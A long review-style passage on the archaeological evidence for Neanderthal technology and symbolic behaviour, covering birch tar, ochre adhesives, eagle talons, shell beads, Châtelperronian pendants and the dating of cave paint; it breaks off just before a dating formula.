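Researchers therefore examined the ancient tar itself. In *Production method of the Königsaue birch tar documents cumulative culture in Neanderthals*, Schmidt, Koch and colleagues (2023) made 61 tar samples by five methods, two above ground and three below. They passed infrared light through powdered tar and recorded the wavelengths it absorbed, which depend on its chemical bonds.

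The clearest difference was in suberin, a tough, water-resistant substance in bark. The underground tars had a strong suberin signal, while the above-ground tars had a weak one or none. This is probably because underground tar drips out of the bark and carries suberin with it, while only vapour reaches a stone beside a flame. Both Königsaue pieces had the signal. A separate test found sooty compounds in tar scraped from a stone, but not in tar from a raised structure or in the artefacts. That test used only one experimental sample of each kind.

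Schmidt and colleagues concluded that Neanderthals had cumulative culture, meaning that they built on what earlier people had worked out, which some researchers had doubted. It was the strongest claim anyone had made based on tar, and four years earlier Schmidt had argued that tar proved little. Someone making tar underground can't see what is happening or correct it, so Schmidt's team thought the maker must have followed a recipe learned from other people. They also thought nobody would have invented such a method from nothing, and that Neanderthals had improved on a simpler one. Neanderthals seemed unlikely to have borrowed the method from modern humans, since no Palaeolithic modern human site has produced chemically confirmed birch tar.

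Kozowyk, Langejans and Poulis (2025), in *Suberin-related bands identified with FTIR are unreliable to differentiate Neanderthal tar production*, then tested 87 new samples. On average they saw the same pattern, but with many exceptions. More than ten of their 48 condensation tars had a suberin signal at least as strong as some pit-roll tars. In another part of the spectrum that Schmidt's team had relied on, 15 of the 39 underground tars looked more like tar made above ground. Reheating can reverse the signal in that part, and Neanderthals would have reheated tar whenever they reused it. The Königsaue pieces also lay among layers of peat, which can contain suberin from roots, and nobody has tested whether this suberin can seep into buried tar.

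Kozowyk's group used a different infrared technique, so its measurements aren't directly comparable with Schmidt's. But the group has generally argued that Neanderthal adhesives were sophisticated, and its results here weakened the best evidence for that. Underground production at Königsaue remains plausible but unproven. The claim of cumulative culture also requires evidence that older Neanderthal tar came from a simpler method, which nobody has shown. One persistent person might also have progressed from a charred roll to a covered pit in a few seasons, without cumulative culture.

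A tar oven would be better evidence than chemistry. Discover Magazine's *75,000-Year-Old Fire Pit Shows Neanderthal Innovation With Tar* describes a cave pit that researchers interpret as a tar oven. The researchers dug a replica, covered the contents with guano, burned dry grass on top and broke through the crust to collect the tar. The work, from gathering wood to fixing a point on a spear, took no more than four hours. The experiment shows that the pit could have worked as a tar oven, though Neanderthals may have used it for something else.

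### Scoring the complexity of tar making

Even if researchers knew which method Neanderthals used, they would still have to decide how demanding it was. In *Measuring ancient technological complexity and its cognitive implications using Petri nets*, Fajardo, Kozowyk and Langejans (2023) tried to quantify the difficulty. A Petri net is a diagram that computer scientists use to study processes. Circles stand for conditions, such as a pit having been dug, and bars stand for events, such as placing a cup in the pit. Arrows connect the circles and bars. An event can happen only when all the conditions leading to it hold.

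The researchers filmed their own tar making, drew a net for each method and calculated three scores. Density is the number of arrows as a share of all the arrows the net could have. The condensation net has 13 conditions, 14 events and 30 arrows, so:

density = 30 ÷ (2 × 13 × 14) = 0.082

Another score, the extended cyclomatic metric, rises with the number of routes through the process. Structuredness rises with the number of steps and also depends on how they nest inside one another.

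| Score | What it is meant to indicate | Condensation | Pit roll | Raised structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | Information to handle at one time | 0.082 | 0.076 | 0.043 |
| Extended cyclomatic | Chances of error, and so the need for planning and self-control | 13 | 31 | 38 |
| Structuredness | Effort needed to learn the process | 38 | 102 | 132 |

Fajardo and colleagues concluded that condensation, though the simplest method in other ways, demands the most attention. The density score is weak evidence for this. As a net grows, the number of possible arrows increases much faster than the number of actual ones, so a small net scores high merely because it is small. All three methods have nearly the same number of arrows per event (2.1, 2.3 and 2.2).

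Schmidt and Tennie (2024), in *Problems with two recent Petri net analyses of Neanderthal adhesive technology*, objected that the analyst decides what counts as a step. The condensation net includes "bark extinguishes", which happens on its own, and someone else might have added "flatten the soil" or left out "place rock". They also criticised a companion paper by the same group, *Scaling Palaeolithic tar production processes exponentially increases behavioural complexity* (2023), which modelled the use of three stones at once and found that, by one measure, this made the process about 120 times as complex. They replied that flames had gone out eight times in their own filmed session with three stones and it hadn't mattered, and that two people had succeeded at their first attempt.

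Fajardo, Kozowyk and Langejans (2024) replied to Schmidt and Tennie that they had followed an explicit rule, counting only events that moved something or changed its physical properties. They noted that the operator switched tasks about every 5 seconds in the three-stone video, compared with 9 seconds for one stone. They also denied claiming that any method was beyond Neanderthals.

The task-switching figures are more useful than the scores because they describe what a person did. An explicit rule makes the nets easier to check, but it doesn't establish a link between the scores and cognitive ability. Nobody has shown that people with better working memory cope better with high-scoring processes, or that people of a given ability fail above a certain score. Without such evidence, a ranking of tar-making methods based on the nets can't be used to rank the makers' cognitive abilities.

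### Ochre and bitumen at Le Moustier

Lyn Wadley has argued that the modern humans who mixed ochre into plant gum in southern Africa needed abstract thought and multitasking, because natural ingredients vary, so makers had to keep adjusting the recipe. Until recently, nobody had found a comparable mixture made by Neanderthals.

*Ochre-based compound adhesives at the Mousterian type-site document complex cognition* (Schmidt, Iovita and colleagues, 2024) reports a compound adhesive on stone tools from Le Moustier in southwestern France. Otto Hauser excavated the tools in 1907, and they had been stored individually wrapped in a Berlin museum since the 1960s. Five of them have red and yellow stains on only one part. The stone under the stains is polished and scratched, as if it had shifted slightly in a soft grip. A milligram of residue from one tool was goethite, a yellowish iron mineral, mixed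 with bitumen, a natural asphalt.

The team used the residue's brightness in a scan to estimate its density at 2.85 grams per cubic centimetre, and from this they calculated that it was 55 percent ochre by weight. But the densities they used for the ingredients, 4.3 for goethite and 1.01 for bitumen, give about 56 percent by volume, which is about 84 percent by weight. Iron also absorbs X-rays strongly, which may have made the residue look denser than it is. The mixture clearly contained a lot of ochre, but the proportion is uncertain, and the team's test mixture may not have matched it.

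In those tests, adding ochre reduced the strength of air-dried bitumen to about a third. It improved cooked liquid bitumen, but the mixture was still a very weak glue. Ochre was useful when the researchers moulded the mixture directly around a stone tool as a grip. Liquid bitumen alone came off on their hands, but with ochre it made a firm grip that wasn't sticky. This fits the polish on the ancient tools.

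The chemical identification depends on one tool, and the tools were excavated so long ago that their age is hard to establish. Their style suggests that Neanderthals made them. If the finding holds, anyone who treats ochre glue as evidence of complex thought in Africa should do the same in France. But people in both places could have made the glue without any theory of adhesives, because a person kneading ochre into bitumen can feel it getting less sticky and stop when it is right.

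### Cord, wood, fire, fat and a tooth

Other Neanderthal crafts have left even less evidence. In 2020 Bruce Hardy and colleagues described a piece of cord about 6 millimetres long from the Abri du Maras, a rock shelter in southeastern France. It is between 52,000 and 41,000 years old. Someone had twisted three bundles of fibre, probably from the inner bark of a conifer, then twisted them together in the opposite direction so that they held together. With cord, people can make nets, bags and bindings. Hardy and colleagues also inferred that the makers understood numbers, but people can learn to ply three strands without counting, as many children do when they plait hair. The main weakness of the evidence is that it consists of a single fragment, although the fragment was stuck to the underside of a stone flake, which makes later contamination less likely.

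Wood survives a little more often. At Poggetti Vecchi in Italy, about 171,000 years ago, people shaped digging sticks from boxwood, one of the hardest woods in Europe, and apparently charred the surface to make it easier to scrape. In 2026, researchers described wooden objects from Abric Romaní, a rock shelter near Barcelona where Neanderthals camped more than 40,000 years ago. Lime-rich water there coated fallen wood in stone, which often preserved its shape after the wood had decayed. It is hard to tell a shaped object from a broken branch, because the stone can keep the outline but lose the tool marks.

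Using fire is much easier than making it, because people can collect burning wood from a wildfire and keep it alight. In 2025 Rob Davis and colleagues reported what may be the oldest known evidence of fire-making, from about 400,000 years ago at Barnham in eastern England. They found a patch of clay that people had heated repeatedly, handaxes shattered by heat and two small pieces of pyrite, a mineral that gives off sparks when struck with flint. Pyrite is rare in the area, so the researchers think people brought it there to light fires. No human bones have been found at Barnham, but the inhabitants were probably early Neanderthals, because a skull of similar age from Swanscombe, in Kent, has Neanderthal features.

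The pyrite is the weak point in the evidence from Barnham, because the two pieces could have got there some other way and nobody has found a flint at the site with clear marks from striking pyrite. Such marks appear on Neanderthal handaxes from France about 50,000 years old. Dennis Sandgathe and colleagues have nevertheless argued that some Neanderthals couldn't make fire, since traces of fire become scarce at certain French caves in cold periods, when people would have needed it most. Both sides may be right about different groups, since a small population could learn to make fire and later lose the skill.

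Neanderthals at Neumark-Nord, in eastern Germany, seem to have extracted fat from bones on a large scale about 125,000 years ago. In 2025 Lutz Kindler and colleagues described the remains of at least 172 large animals, mostly horses, deer and cattle, beside an ancient lake. Neanderthals had cracked the bones for marrow and then smashed the greasiest parts into tens of thousands of small pieces. The researchers think the Neanderthals heated these pieces in water and skimmed off the fat. This takes so much work and fuel that it is worthwhile only with many bones at once, so they may have stored carcass parts until they had enough. If so, it is some of the best evidence that Neanderthals planned over days or weeks. But no container survives, and the researchers infer the boiling from how the bones were broken and where they were left. A container made of bark or hide would have rotted away,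 and it would work over a fire because the water inside keeps it from burning.

In 2026 researchers interpreted damage to a 59,000-year-old Neanderthal tooth as dentistry. David Frayer and colleagues had already reported toothpick grooves and scratches around a badly positioned tooth from Krapina in Croatia, about 130,000 years old, and suggested that its owner had been trying to relieve the discomfort. The main doubt about such cases is whether the marks come from treatment or from ordinary picking, chewing or damage in the ground. Wear on top of the marks would show that the person went on using the tooth. Even if the marks come from treatment, poking at a sore tooth requires only that someone connect the pain with its source. Deliberate drilling by another person would require much more, since the patient would have to accept worse pain now for relief later.

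### Expert skill and working memory

Thomas Wynn and Frederick Coolidge can accept most of these achievements and still believe in a cognitive gap. They distinguish two ways of solving a practical problem. One is expertise, which relies mainly on long-term memory. An experienced blacksmith can tell from the colour of the iron what to do next. Wynn and Coolidge think Neanderthals were as good at this as any modern human, and they regard Levallois toolmaking as a good example.

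Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind and work with it despite distractions. People depend on it when habit is not enough and they have to compare plans or imagine something nobody has tried. Wynn and Coolidge propose that a genetic change slightly increased this ability in modern humans. On their account, Neanderthals learned difficult crafts very well but seldom invented new ones.

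Traps and snares would be the clearest technological evidence for Wynn and Coolidge's view. A trapper has to picture how an animal will behave when nobody is there, set a device for that moment and leave without food. In skilled stoneworking, by contrast, the maker can see the result of each blow and use it to decide on the next. If modern humans regularly used traps and Neanderthals living among the same animals did not, that would be the kind of difference Wynn and Coolidge predict.

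Archaeologists can't yet compare how Neanderthals and modern humans used snares. The case for early snares in Africa depends largely on the bones of small forest antelopes at Sibudu Cave in South Africa, which would have been hard to catch with spears, but nobody has found the snares themselves. In 2014, Paola Villa and Wil Roebroeks reviewed claims that Neanderthals had technological failings, including a lack of traps, and concluded that the archaeological evidence didn't support those claims. The cord from the Abri du Maras shows that Neanderthals had a suitable material for snares, but not that they made any.

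Underground tar making is better evidence of planning than most Neanderthal techniques, because the maker has to prepare everything in advance and then wait without seeing the result. If researchers could confirm it at Königsaue, it would count against a severe limit on planning. Wynn and Coolidge could reply that someone who had made tar fifty times was relying on expertise. That reply would be reasonable, but it shows why their hypothesis is difficult to test. Working memory would have mattered most when someone first invented the technique, but archaeologists nearly always find the results of an established routine, and almost any routine can be attributed to expertise.

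The remaining possible difference is the rate of invention. *Scaling Palaeolithic tar production processes* notes that the two populations may have had similar expertise, and that other researchers have argued they differed in innovation. But a larger, better-connected population would produce and keep more inventions even without a cognitive advantage. And if Neanderthals had slightly smaller working memories on average, many of them could still have come up with these inventions.

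### The small points from Grotte Mandrin

The bow is the best candidate for a technology that modern humans had and Neanderthals lacked. At Grotte Mandrin, the layer with the possible modern human milk tooth also held hundreds of very small, regular stone points, about 54,000 years old. Laure Metz and colleagues (2023) compared the breaks and scratches on these points with damage on replicas they had used as weapons, and concluded that many of the points had tipped arrows.

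Their argument depends on the size of the points as well as the damage to them. A point has to open a hole wide enough for the shaft behind it, so a tiny point works only on a thin shaft. Such a weapon is very light, so it must travel fast to wound a large animal. A bow can give it that speed, but a human arm can't. The Neanderthal layers above and below contain larger points, which suit spears, and nothing like the small ones.

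No bow, string or arrow shaft survives at Mandrin, so bow use there is inferred from the points. *Functional characterization of Mousterian tools from the Caucasus* notes that researchers still disagree about how well some kinds of impact fracture identify projectiles. Some of the points might have tipped light darts launched with a spear-thrower. The link between the points and modern humans depends heavily on one child's tooth. Still, the number of points and their consistent size are hard to explain without some kind of light, fast weapon. Points from Sibudu also suggest that people in southern Africa had bows by about 64,000 years ago.

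Suppose that Metz and colleagues are right, and that Neanderthals never used bows. A bow is hard to invent because its maker has to store energy in bent wood, release it through a string and match the arrow to both, and no part is any use for shooting without the others. Wynn and Coolidge would expect working memory to matter for this sort of problem.

But many modern humans have lived without bows. When Europeans arrived in Australia, Aboriginal people across nearly the whole continent hunted with spears, although islanders in the Torres Strait, just to the north, used bows. The oldest definite arrows in Europe, from Stellmoor in northern Germany, are only about 12,000 years old. Wooden arrows rarely survive, so people surely had them earlier, but there is little evidence that the modern humans who replaced the Neanderthals all carried bows. A group's lack of bows is therefore weak evidence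 that it couldn't invent or use them.

Bows could still have helped modern humans. An archer can kill from a safe distance and try again if the first arrow misses, while a hunter with a thrusting spear has to get close to a wounded animal. A group could inherit bow technology from its ancestors without being more intelligent than its neighbours. The advantage wasn't decisive at Mandrin, at least, where the people with the small points disappeared and Neanderthals moved back in and lived for thousands more years.

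## Eagle talons, shells and pigments

Archaeologists usually treat ornaments as better evidence of symbolic thought than tools, because an ornament's use can depend on a shared meaning. A necklace that marks its wearer as a member of a certain family works only if other people have learned what it means, whereas an archer can use a bow that nobody else understands. But people can also wear a pretty object just for their own pleasure, so finding the same unusual object repeatedly is stronger evidence than a single odd find.

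### Meat, claws and feathers

Most of the ornaments credited to Neanderthals are parts of birds. But Neanderthals also ate birds, including at least one golden eagle at Axlor in northern Spain, according to *First data of Neandertal bird and carnivore exploitation in the Cantabrian Region*. So archaeologists use the location of cut marks to work out what someone wanted from a carcass. An eagle's toe has almost no meat on it, so a person who cut through the tendons at the base of a claw probably wanted the claw. Cuts and scrapes along the wing bones suggest that the person wanted the long flight feathers.

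Animals and people can also scratch a bone by trampling it into sandy ground, but trampling usually leaves many fine, scattered marks. A stone knife leaves deeper, V-shaped grooves where a butcher would need to cut. If someone then wore the object, a string or neighbouring bead may have polished it, and traces of pigment or fibre may survive. The choice of species also suggests deliberate collection, because large eagles are rare and hard to catch.

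*A decorated raven bone from the Zaskalnaya VI (Kolosovskaya) Neanderthal site, Crimea* lists 16 sites in France, Italy, Croatia and Gibraltar where claw bones from seven bird species have cut marks. Morin and Laroulandie (2012), in *Presumed Symbolic Use of Diurnal Raptors by Neanderthals*, described examples from about 90,000 years ago at Combe-Grenal and 60,000 to 40,000 years ago at Les Fieux, both in France. Romandini, Peresani and colleagues (2014), in *Convergent Evidence of Eagle Talons Used by Late Neanderthals in Europe*, added golden eagle toe bones, roughly 50,000 years old, from Rio Secco in Italy and Grotte Mandrin.

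Evidence that Neanderthals took feathers comes from seven sites, including Gorham's Cave and Vanguard Cave in Gibraltar. In *Birds of a Feather*, Finlayson, Brown and colleagues (2012) argued that Neanderthals there took flight feathers from birds of prey and members of the crow family. The wing bones of these birds carry little meat, so removing feathers is a sensible explanation for the cut marks on them, although a cook might also cut off the wings to get them out of the way. The feathers have rotted, and nobody can tell whether Neanderthals wore them, slept on them or used them as brushes.

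### The Krapina talons

The best case for a Neanderthal ornament comes from Krapina, a rock shelter in northwestern Croatia. Dragutin Gorjanović-Kramberger excavated it between 1899 and 1905 and found hundreds of Neanderthal bones and teeth that are about 130,000 years old. He also found eight talons and a toe bone from white-tailed eagles. Although he recorded cut marks on many other bones, he missed the ones on the talons.

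Radovčić, Oros Sršen and colleagues identified the marks more than a century later in *Evidence for Neandertal Jewelry* (2015). Four of the talons have cuts near the joint. The toe bone has at least 21 cuts and fits one of the talons, so the two probably came from the same foot. On most of the talons, the edges of the cuts are worn smooth, whereas cuts on other bones from the site are mostly sharp. All eight talons have small shiny or rubbed patches in places where a living eagle's talons would not touch each other. The three largest also have a small nick about a centimetre from the joint.

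The researchers concluded that the talons had hung together on a necklace or bracelet, where the string smoothed the cuts and the talons polished one another. The talons came from at least three birds, so someone probably collected them on several occasions. No other Neanderthal site has produced more than one talon from a single layer.

The evidence that Neanderthals removed the talons is much stronger than the evidence that they strung them together. Only one talon carries a pencil mark recording its layer. Radovčić and her colleagues assigned the others to the same layer from Gorjanović-Kramberger's description and because their colour and preservation match. Even if all eight lay in one layer, people could have dropped them there years or centuries apart. To interpret the polish, the team relied on experiments with shell beads and did not test fresh talons. The shells became polished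 only when they touched each other and the string was wet with vinegar and ochre, a stand-in for sweat. Talons carried loose in a pouch might develop similar polish. The team also could not rule out natural causes for the nicks.

Five years later, the team examined one talon more closely in *Surface analysis of an eagle talon from Krapina* (Radovčić, Birarda and colleagues, 2020). They found a tiny fibre inside a cut mark, under a thin natural coating of silicate. Using infrared light, they identified collagen, the protein in skin and sinew, in the fibre. They also found red and yellow ochre, which does not occur naturally in the shelter, and some charcoal that may have come from a nearby hearth.

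If the fibre is a piece of the string, it answers the objection that none of the talons has a hole, since people can tie a cord around the thick end. But someone cutting through a tendon could easily leave a shred of it in the cut. The team thinks this unlikely because the wear suggests that the talon had been separate from the foot for some time. They also write that the talon had no shellac to complicate the analysis, but their 2015 description mentions varnish in its nick and lacquer over part of a polished patch. The coating over the fibre makes modern contamination less likely, but nobody knows exactly when it formed.

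The ochre is harder to explain away, though it could have rubbed off someone's hands. Neanderthals at Krapina very likely collected eagle claws for something other than food, and a necklace is a good guess. The site is far older than any known modern human presence in that part of Europe, so they can't have copied the idea from the people who later replaced them.

A find from Cova Foradada, near the coast southwest of Barcelona, is weaker evidence. In 2019 Antonio Rodríguez-Hidalgo and colleagues described a single imperial eagle toe bone with cut marks, which they attributed to the removal of the talon. The talon is missing. Excavators assign the bone's layer to the Châtelperronian, a stone tool industry from the time when modern humans replaced Neanderthals. According to *The Middle-to-Upper Paleolithic transition occupations from Cova Foradada (Calafell, NE Iberia)*, that layer contained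 eight blades or pieces of blade with one deliberately blunted edge, a typical Châtelperronian form. If modern humans made those tools, they may also have removed the talon.

### Shells with ready-made holes

In 2010 João Zilhão and colleagues argued that Neanderthals had worn shells at Cueva de los Aviones, a sea cave in southeastern Spain. Several cockle-like shells had a hole near the hinge that a string could pass through. An oyster shell contained traces of reddish pigment mixed with other ground minerals, as if someone had used it to hold paint.

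The usual objection is that the holes are natural. Waves wear through the thin part of a shell, and people can find shells with such holes on beaches today. Bachellerie, Gravina and colleagues (2025), in *Châtelperronian cultural diversity at its western limits*, find no clear evidence of use as ornaments on any of the shells known from earlier Neanderthal sites. A shell with a natural hole could still have been used as a bead, however. Modern humans at Qafzeh in Israel also collected naturally pierced shells, and researchers found wear from string on some of them. Similar wear on the Aviones shells would make a much stronger case that they were ornaments.

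The age of the shells matters because it affects whether their owners could have met modern humans. Radiocarbon dates put them at roughly 50,000 to 45,000 years old. In 2018 Dirk Hoffmann and colleagues used uranium-thorium dating on a mineral crust over the deposit and concluded that the shells were at least 115,000 years old. The results may conflict less than they seem to, because radiocarbon dating reaches its limit at around 50,000 years and a little contamination can make a much older shell look that young. But the older date is for the crust, so it applies to the shells only if the crust formed after people left them there.

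A shell from Fumane Cave in northern Italy avoids some of these problems. *An Ochered Fossil Marine Shell From the Mousterian of Fumane Cave, Italy* (Peresani, Vanhaeren and colleagues, 2013) describes a fossil sea shell from a Neanderthal layer at least 45,000 years old. Its nearest likely source was more than 100 kilometres away. Someone apparently smeared red pigment over the outside, and the inner lip is scratched. A fossil shell can't be eaten, and it is hard to think of a practical reason to paint one. But this is a single broken shell, and it could reflect only one person's curiosity.

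### Ochre, from powder to crayons

Pigment is far more common than claws or shells. *Evidence for symbolic use of ochre by Micoquian Neanderthals in Crimea* (d'Errico, Mauran and colleagues, 2025) traces its use in Europe to Terra Amata in southern France, where excavators found 77 pieces of ochre about 380,000 years old, several of them ground or scraped. People at Maastricht-Belvédère in the Netherlands were using ochre by about 250,000 years ago. In Africa, 87 sites between 500,000 and 40,000 years old have yielded more than 25,000 pieces, and ochre appears regularly there from about 160,000 years ago. Neanderthals worked ochre with much the same techniques as people in Africa.

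Most of this ochre could have had a practical use, as at Le Moustier, where it made bitumen less sticky. At the Grotte du Renne, a cave in Burgundy, there is ochre on bone tools for piercing and softening hides, so people probably used it in tanning. Neanderthals also collected black manganese minerals, which can be used as body paint but also help wood catch fire. Even deliberate colouring isn't necessarily symbolic. Bearded vultures, for example, stain their feathers in rusty pools, for reasons biologists still debate.

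In the Crimean study, D'Errico and colleagues looked for pieces of ochre that practical uses could not explain. They examined 14 pieces from three Crimean rock shelters and two more from a site in northern Ukraine, and singled out three. One is a yellow stick 4.5 centimetres long that someone scraped into shape, ground to a point and sharpened again after use. Another seems to be the broken base of a similar crayon. The third is a small flat piece with a row of nearly parallel lines, all cut in the same direction with the same tool. Its raised parts are smooth from handling.

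People don't need a sharp point to rub ochre into a hide, so the researchers think the crayons were for drawing lines on skin, clothing or stone. The main objection comes from Lyn Wadley's experiments, in which she ground lumps of ochre to make powder and some ended up crayon-shaped by accident. D'Errico and colleagues reply that accidental crayons have the same wear on the tip as on the sides, whereas the Crimean maker used several techniques in turn to keep the point sharp. This is a good reply for the complete crayon, but not for the broken one, because its tip is missing.

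Even if the complete crayon was a drawing tool, the drawings may not have stood for anything. A Neanderthal could have used it to mark where to cut a hide, as a tailor uses chalk. The crayon is also harder to date because it came from a trench rather than one of the numbered layers. The engraved piece may be better evidence, since cutting neat lines is a poor way to get powder, but a person could enjoy making a regular pattern without meaning anything by it. We also can't tell from three pieces out of 16 how common such objects were, because the researchers chose well-preserved pieces that already looked modified.

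### Pendants at the Grotte du Renne

The pendants from the Grotte du Renne are plainly ornaments, but archaeologists disagree over who made them. André Leroi-Gourhan excavated the cave between 1949 and 1963. In three Châtelperronian layers he found animal teeth pierced or grooved for hanging, along with bone awls, large amounts of pigment and Neanderthal teeth. The layers below contained the Mousterian, the usual Neanderthal industry of the Middle Palaeolithic. The layer above contained the Protoaurignacian, an early Upper Palaeolithic industry that most archaeologists attribute to modern humans.

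If the layers had mixed, the pendants could have moved down from the modern human layer, or the Neanderthal teeth could have moved up from the Mousterian ones. Higham, Ramsey and Basell's *Radiocarbon dating & Bayesian modelling from the Grotte du Renne* refers to the 31 radiocarbon dates that their team had published in 2010. More than a third didn't fit the order of the layers. Of the 21 samples from the Châtelperronian, eight had dates that overlapped with the Protoaurignacian or fell after it began. The team concluded that objects had moved between layers, so nobody could safely connect the pendants with the Neanderthals.

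Caron, d'Errico and colleagues (2011) tested this in *The Reality of Neandertal Symbolic Behavior at the Grotte du Renne* by counting how many objects of each kind lay in each layer.

| Layer | Industry | Ornaments | Neanderthal teeth | Châtelperronian points | Levallois flakes | Bladelets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VII | Protoaurignacian | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3,087 |
| VIII | Châtelperronian | 8 | 1 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
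| IX | Châtelperronian | 2 | 3 | 67 | 0 | 0 |
| X | Châtelperronian | 29 | 25 | 284 | 0 | 0 |
| XI–XIV | Mousterian | 0 | 5 | 2 | 26 | 0 |

If the ornaments had moved down from layer VII, they should have become rarer with depth, but most were in layer X, the deepest of the three Châtelperronian layers. Some of layer VII's 3,087 bladelets (very small blades) should also have moved down, but none did. If the Neanderthal teeth had moved up from the Mousterian layers, most of the teeth should still be in those layers, and some Levallois flakes should have moved up too. Caron and colleagues calculated that, even on assumptions favourable to mixing, at most one of the 39 ornaments and seven of the 29 teeth in the Châtelperronian layers could have come from other layers.

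They blamed the odd dates on contamination. So little radiocarbon survives in a 40,000-year-old bone that adding 0.6 percent modern carbon makes it look 35,000 years old. Museum staff had treated many of the bones with glues and preservatives, and 84 percent of the 2010 dates came from treated samples.

This is a strong argument against general mixing, but it is weaker against small movements. Caron and colleagues accept that four fragments of ivory ornament in layer VIII probably came from layer VII, so ornaments could evidently move without bladelets. But the movement of four fragments near the boundary doesn't explain 29 ornaments in the bottom layer. Archaeologists have also found tooth pendants in Châtelperronian deposits at Quinçay in western France, where there was no Protoaurignacian or Aurignacian layer above for them to fall from. The people who made Châtelperronian tools, whoever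 they were, very probably wore pendants.

Hublin, Talamo and Julien then used a new series of dates, in *Radiocarbon dates from the Grotte du Renne and Saint-Césaire*, to argue that Neanderthals made the Châtelperronian artifacts. The new dates placed the Châtelperronian at the Grotte du Renne between roughly 44,500 and 41,000 years ago, and were far less disordered than the 2010 series. Higham's team disputed their interpretation.

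### Whose bones lay in the layers

Researchers could not tell from the layers' dates whether the human bones belonged there, so they analysed the bones themselves. In 2016 Welker, Hajdinjak, Talamo and colleagues studied bone fragments too small to identify by shape (*Palaeoproteomic evidence identifies archaic hominins associated with the Châtelperronian*). They used differences in collagen to separate the human fragments from the animal ones. They then found a protein variant typical of Neanderthals and their relatives, and recovered Neanderthal mitochondrial DNA.

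One of these pieces, part of a skull from layer X, gave a radiocarbon date of about 42,300 to 40,700 years ago. This fits the Châtelperronian and is too young for the Mousterian layers below. But it is the only direct date on a human bone from these layers, and it could also be affected by contamination. About half a percent of modern carbon would make a 45,000-year-old Mousterian bone look this young. Mitochondrial DNA also can't show whether the person had modern human ancestors on the father's side.

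The discovery of a newborn's hip bone in the collection complicated the evidence. Gicqueau, Schuh and colleagues (2023), in *Anatomically modern human in the Châtelperronian hominin collection*, compared its shape with the hip bones of two Neanderthal newborns and 32 recent babies. It fell slightly outside the recent range but differed clearly from both Neanderthals, so they identified it as an early modern human. Two Neanderthals are a very small sample, and one of their hip bones was damaged. The newly identified bone came from a level at the bottom of the Châtelperronian sequence that also contained 11 Neanderthal remains.

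The baby's hip bone may have moved down from the Protoaurignacian layer, or both populations may have used the cave in the same period, either living together or taking turns. Gicqueau and colleagues think it unlikely that modern humans made everything and that all the Neanderthal bones came up from below. If the bones had come from the Mousterian layer beneath, we would expect more of them there, but it contains only six Neanderthal remains, compared with 38 in the Châtelperronian layers. Nobody has dated the hip bone, which is very thin and has been heavily handled and preserved.

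The other famous evidence linking Neanderthals to the Châtelperronian is weaker. In 1979 excavators at Saint-Césaire in western France found a partial Neanderthal skeleton in what they took to be a Châtelperronian layer. *No Reliable Evidence for a Neanderthal-Châtelperronian Association at La Roche-à-Pierrot, Saint-Césaire* (2018) showed that the layer contained mostly Middle Palaeolithic tools with a few Châtelperronian ones mixed in, so the skeleton could belong with either group of tools.

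In newer excavations at Saint-Césaire, Bachellerie and colleagues found 30 whole or broken periwinkle shells with holes, along with 96 pieces of pigment, some from sources at least 40 kilometres away. Only one shell shows wear from use, and the team also found shells without holes, so people were probably making beads there. The layer contains 246 recognisable Middle Palaeolithic artefacts and 37 Châtelperronian ones, but the shells and pigments cluster with the Châtelperronian tools. Nobody has found beads like these at Middle Palaeolithic sites. People around the Mediterranean were using shell beads at about the same time, so Bachellerie and colleagues ask whether the makers had learned from early modern humans or were modern humans themselves.

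### Copying the newcomers

Many archaeologists have argued that if Neanderthals did make the pendants, they did so by copying modern humans, a process called acculturation. Paul Mellars thought it would be an "impossible coincidence" if Neanderthals, after more than 200,000 years, had invented pendants independently just as modern humans were arriving with them.

D'Errico, Zilhão and colleagues replied in 1998 that the Châtelperronian craftsmen had their own ways of preparing teeth for hanging, and that the industry began before modern humans reached the region. The second point is harder to defend now, because modern humans were in Europe before the earliest dates for the Châtelperronian at the Grotte du Renne. In *A Data-Driven Paradigm Shift for the Middle-to-Upper Palaeolithic Transition*, Zilhão, d'Errico and colleagues (2024) still reject acculturation and question the evidence linking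 the early industries of central and southeastern Europe to modern humans. But DNA has identified modern humans at Bacho Kiro in Bulgaria and Ranis in Germany, so contact was at least possible.

Direct evidence of contact in France is poor. At Châtelperron, the site that gave the industry its name, layers left by the two groups once seemed to alternate, which suggested that they had been neighbours. *Analysis of Aurignacian interstratification at the Chatelperronian-type site* found the layering too unclear to support this. The timing makes copying plausible, but nobody has shown that it happened.

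Whether Neanderthals invented ornaments or copied them from modern humans matters less for judging their cognitive capacity than the long argument suggests. Nearly everyone who wears jewellery learned to do so from someone else. If Neanderthals saw modern humans' pendants, made their own in a different way and used them as signals, they had the capacity for symbols. Copying would count against them only if they imitated the pendants without understanding them, and a tooth pendant would look the same in either case. Independent invention would also show that they could come up with the practice unaided, which the Krapina talons already suggest if they were ornaments.

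### Authorship in 2025 and 2026

Archaeologists are less confident that Neanderthals made the Châtelperronian than they were 20 years ago. *Stone tools in shifting sands*, a review, regards it as a fully Upper Palaeolithic industry and treats its makers as unknown. *Arrow heads at Obi-Rakhmat (Uzbekistan) 80 ka ago?* (2025) doubts the link with Neanderthals even at the Grotte du Renne. *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* (2025) assumes in its population model that Neanderthals made the industry, but accepts that recent work has not resolved who did. *Lithic Miniaturization Provides a Signature of an MIS4‐3 Southern Dispersal* (2026) calls the industry "somewhat controversially associated" with modern humans.

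The bones from the Grotte du Renne still make it more likely than not that Neanderthals were at least among the makers there, but this conclusion rests on one cave, excavated more than 60 years ago, and may not hold for the industry as a whole. DNA from the pendants might provide more evidence. In 2023 Elena Essel and colleagues recovered human DNA from a much younger deer-tooth pendant from Denisova Cave in Siberia and found that a woman had made or worn it. The same method could in principle identify who wore the Châtelperronian pendants, but people have handled those since the 1950s, so modern DNA may have obscured any that the original owners left.

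## Cave markings, engravings and underground structures

Archaeologists usually can't date a mark on a cave wall from the objects found beside it, because a wall has no layers. This also means the paint can't have moved between layers, as the pendants at the Grotte du Renne may have. Radiocarbon dating works only on paint that contains carbon, such as charcoal. The marks that may be the oldest in Spain are in red ochre, which contains none, so the argument over whether Neanderthals painted caves is mostly about a different dating method.

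### How a mineral crust dates paint

Water seeping through limestone dissolves some of the rock and leaves a thin crust of calcite where it runs down a cave wall. The water carries a little uranium but almost no thorium, which hardly dissolves. Inside the new calcite, uranium-234 slowly decays into thorium-230, so the amount of thorium shows how long ago the calcite formed. If the calcite lies over paint, uranium-thorium dating gives a minimum age for the paint. The paint could be much older, because the crust may have started growing thousands of years after the painting was made.

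In simplified form, the calculation is:

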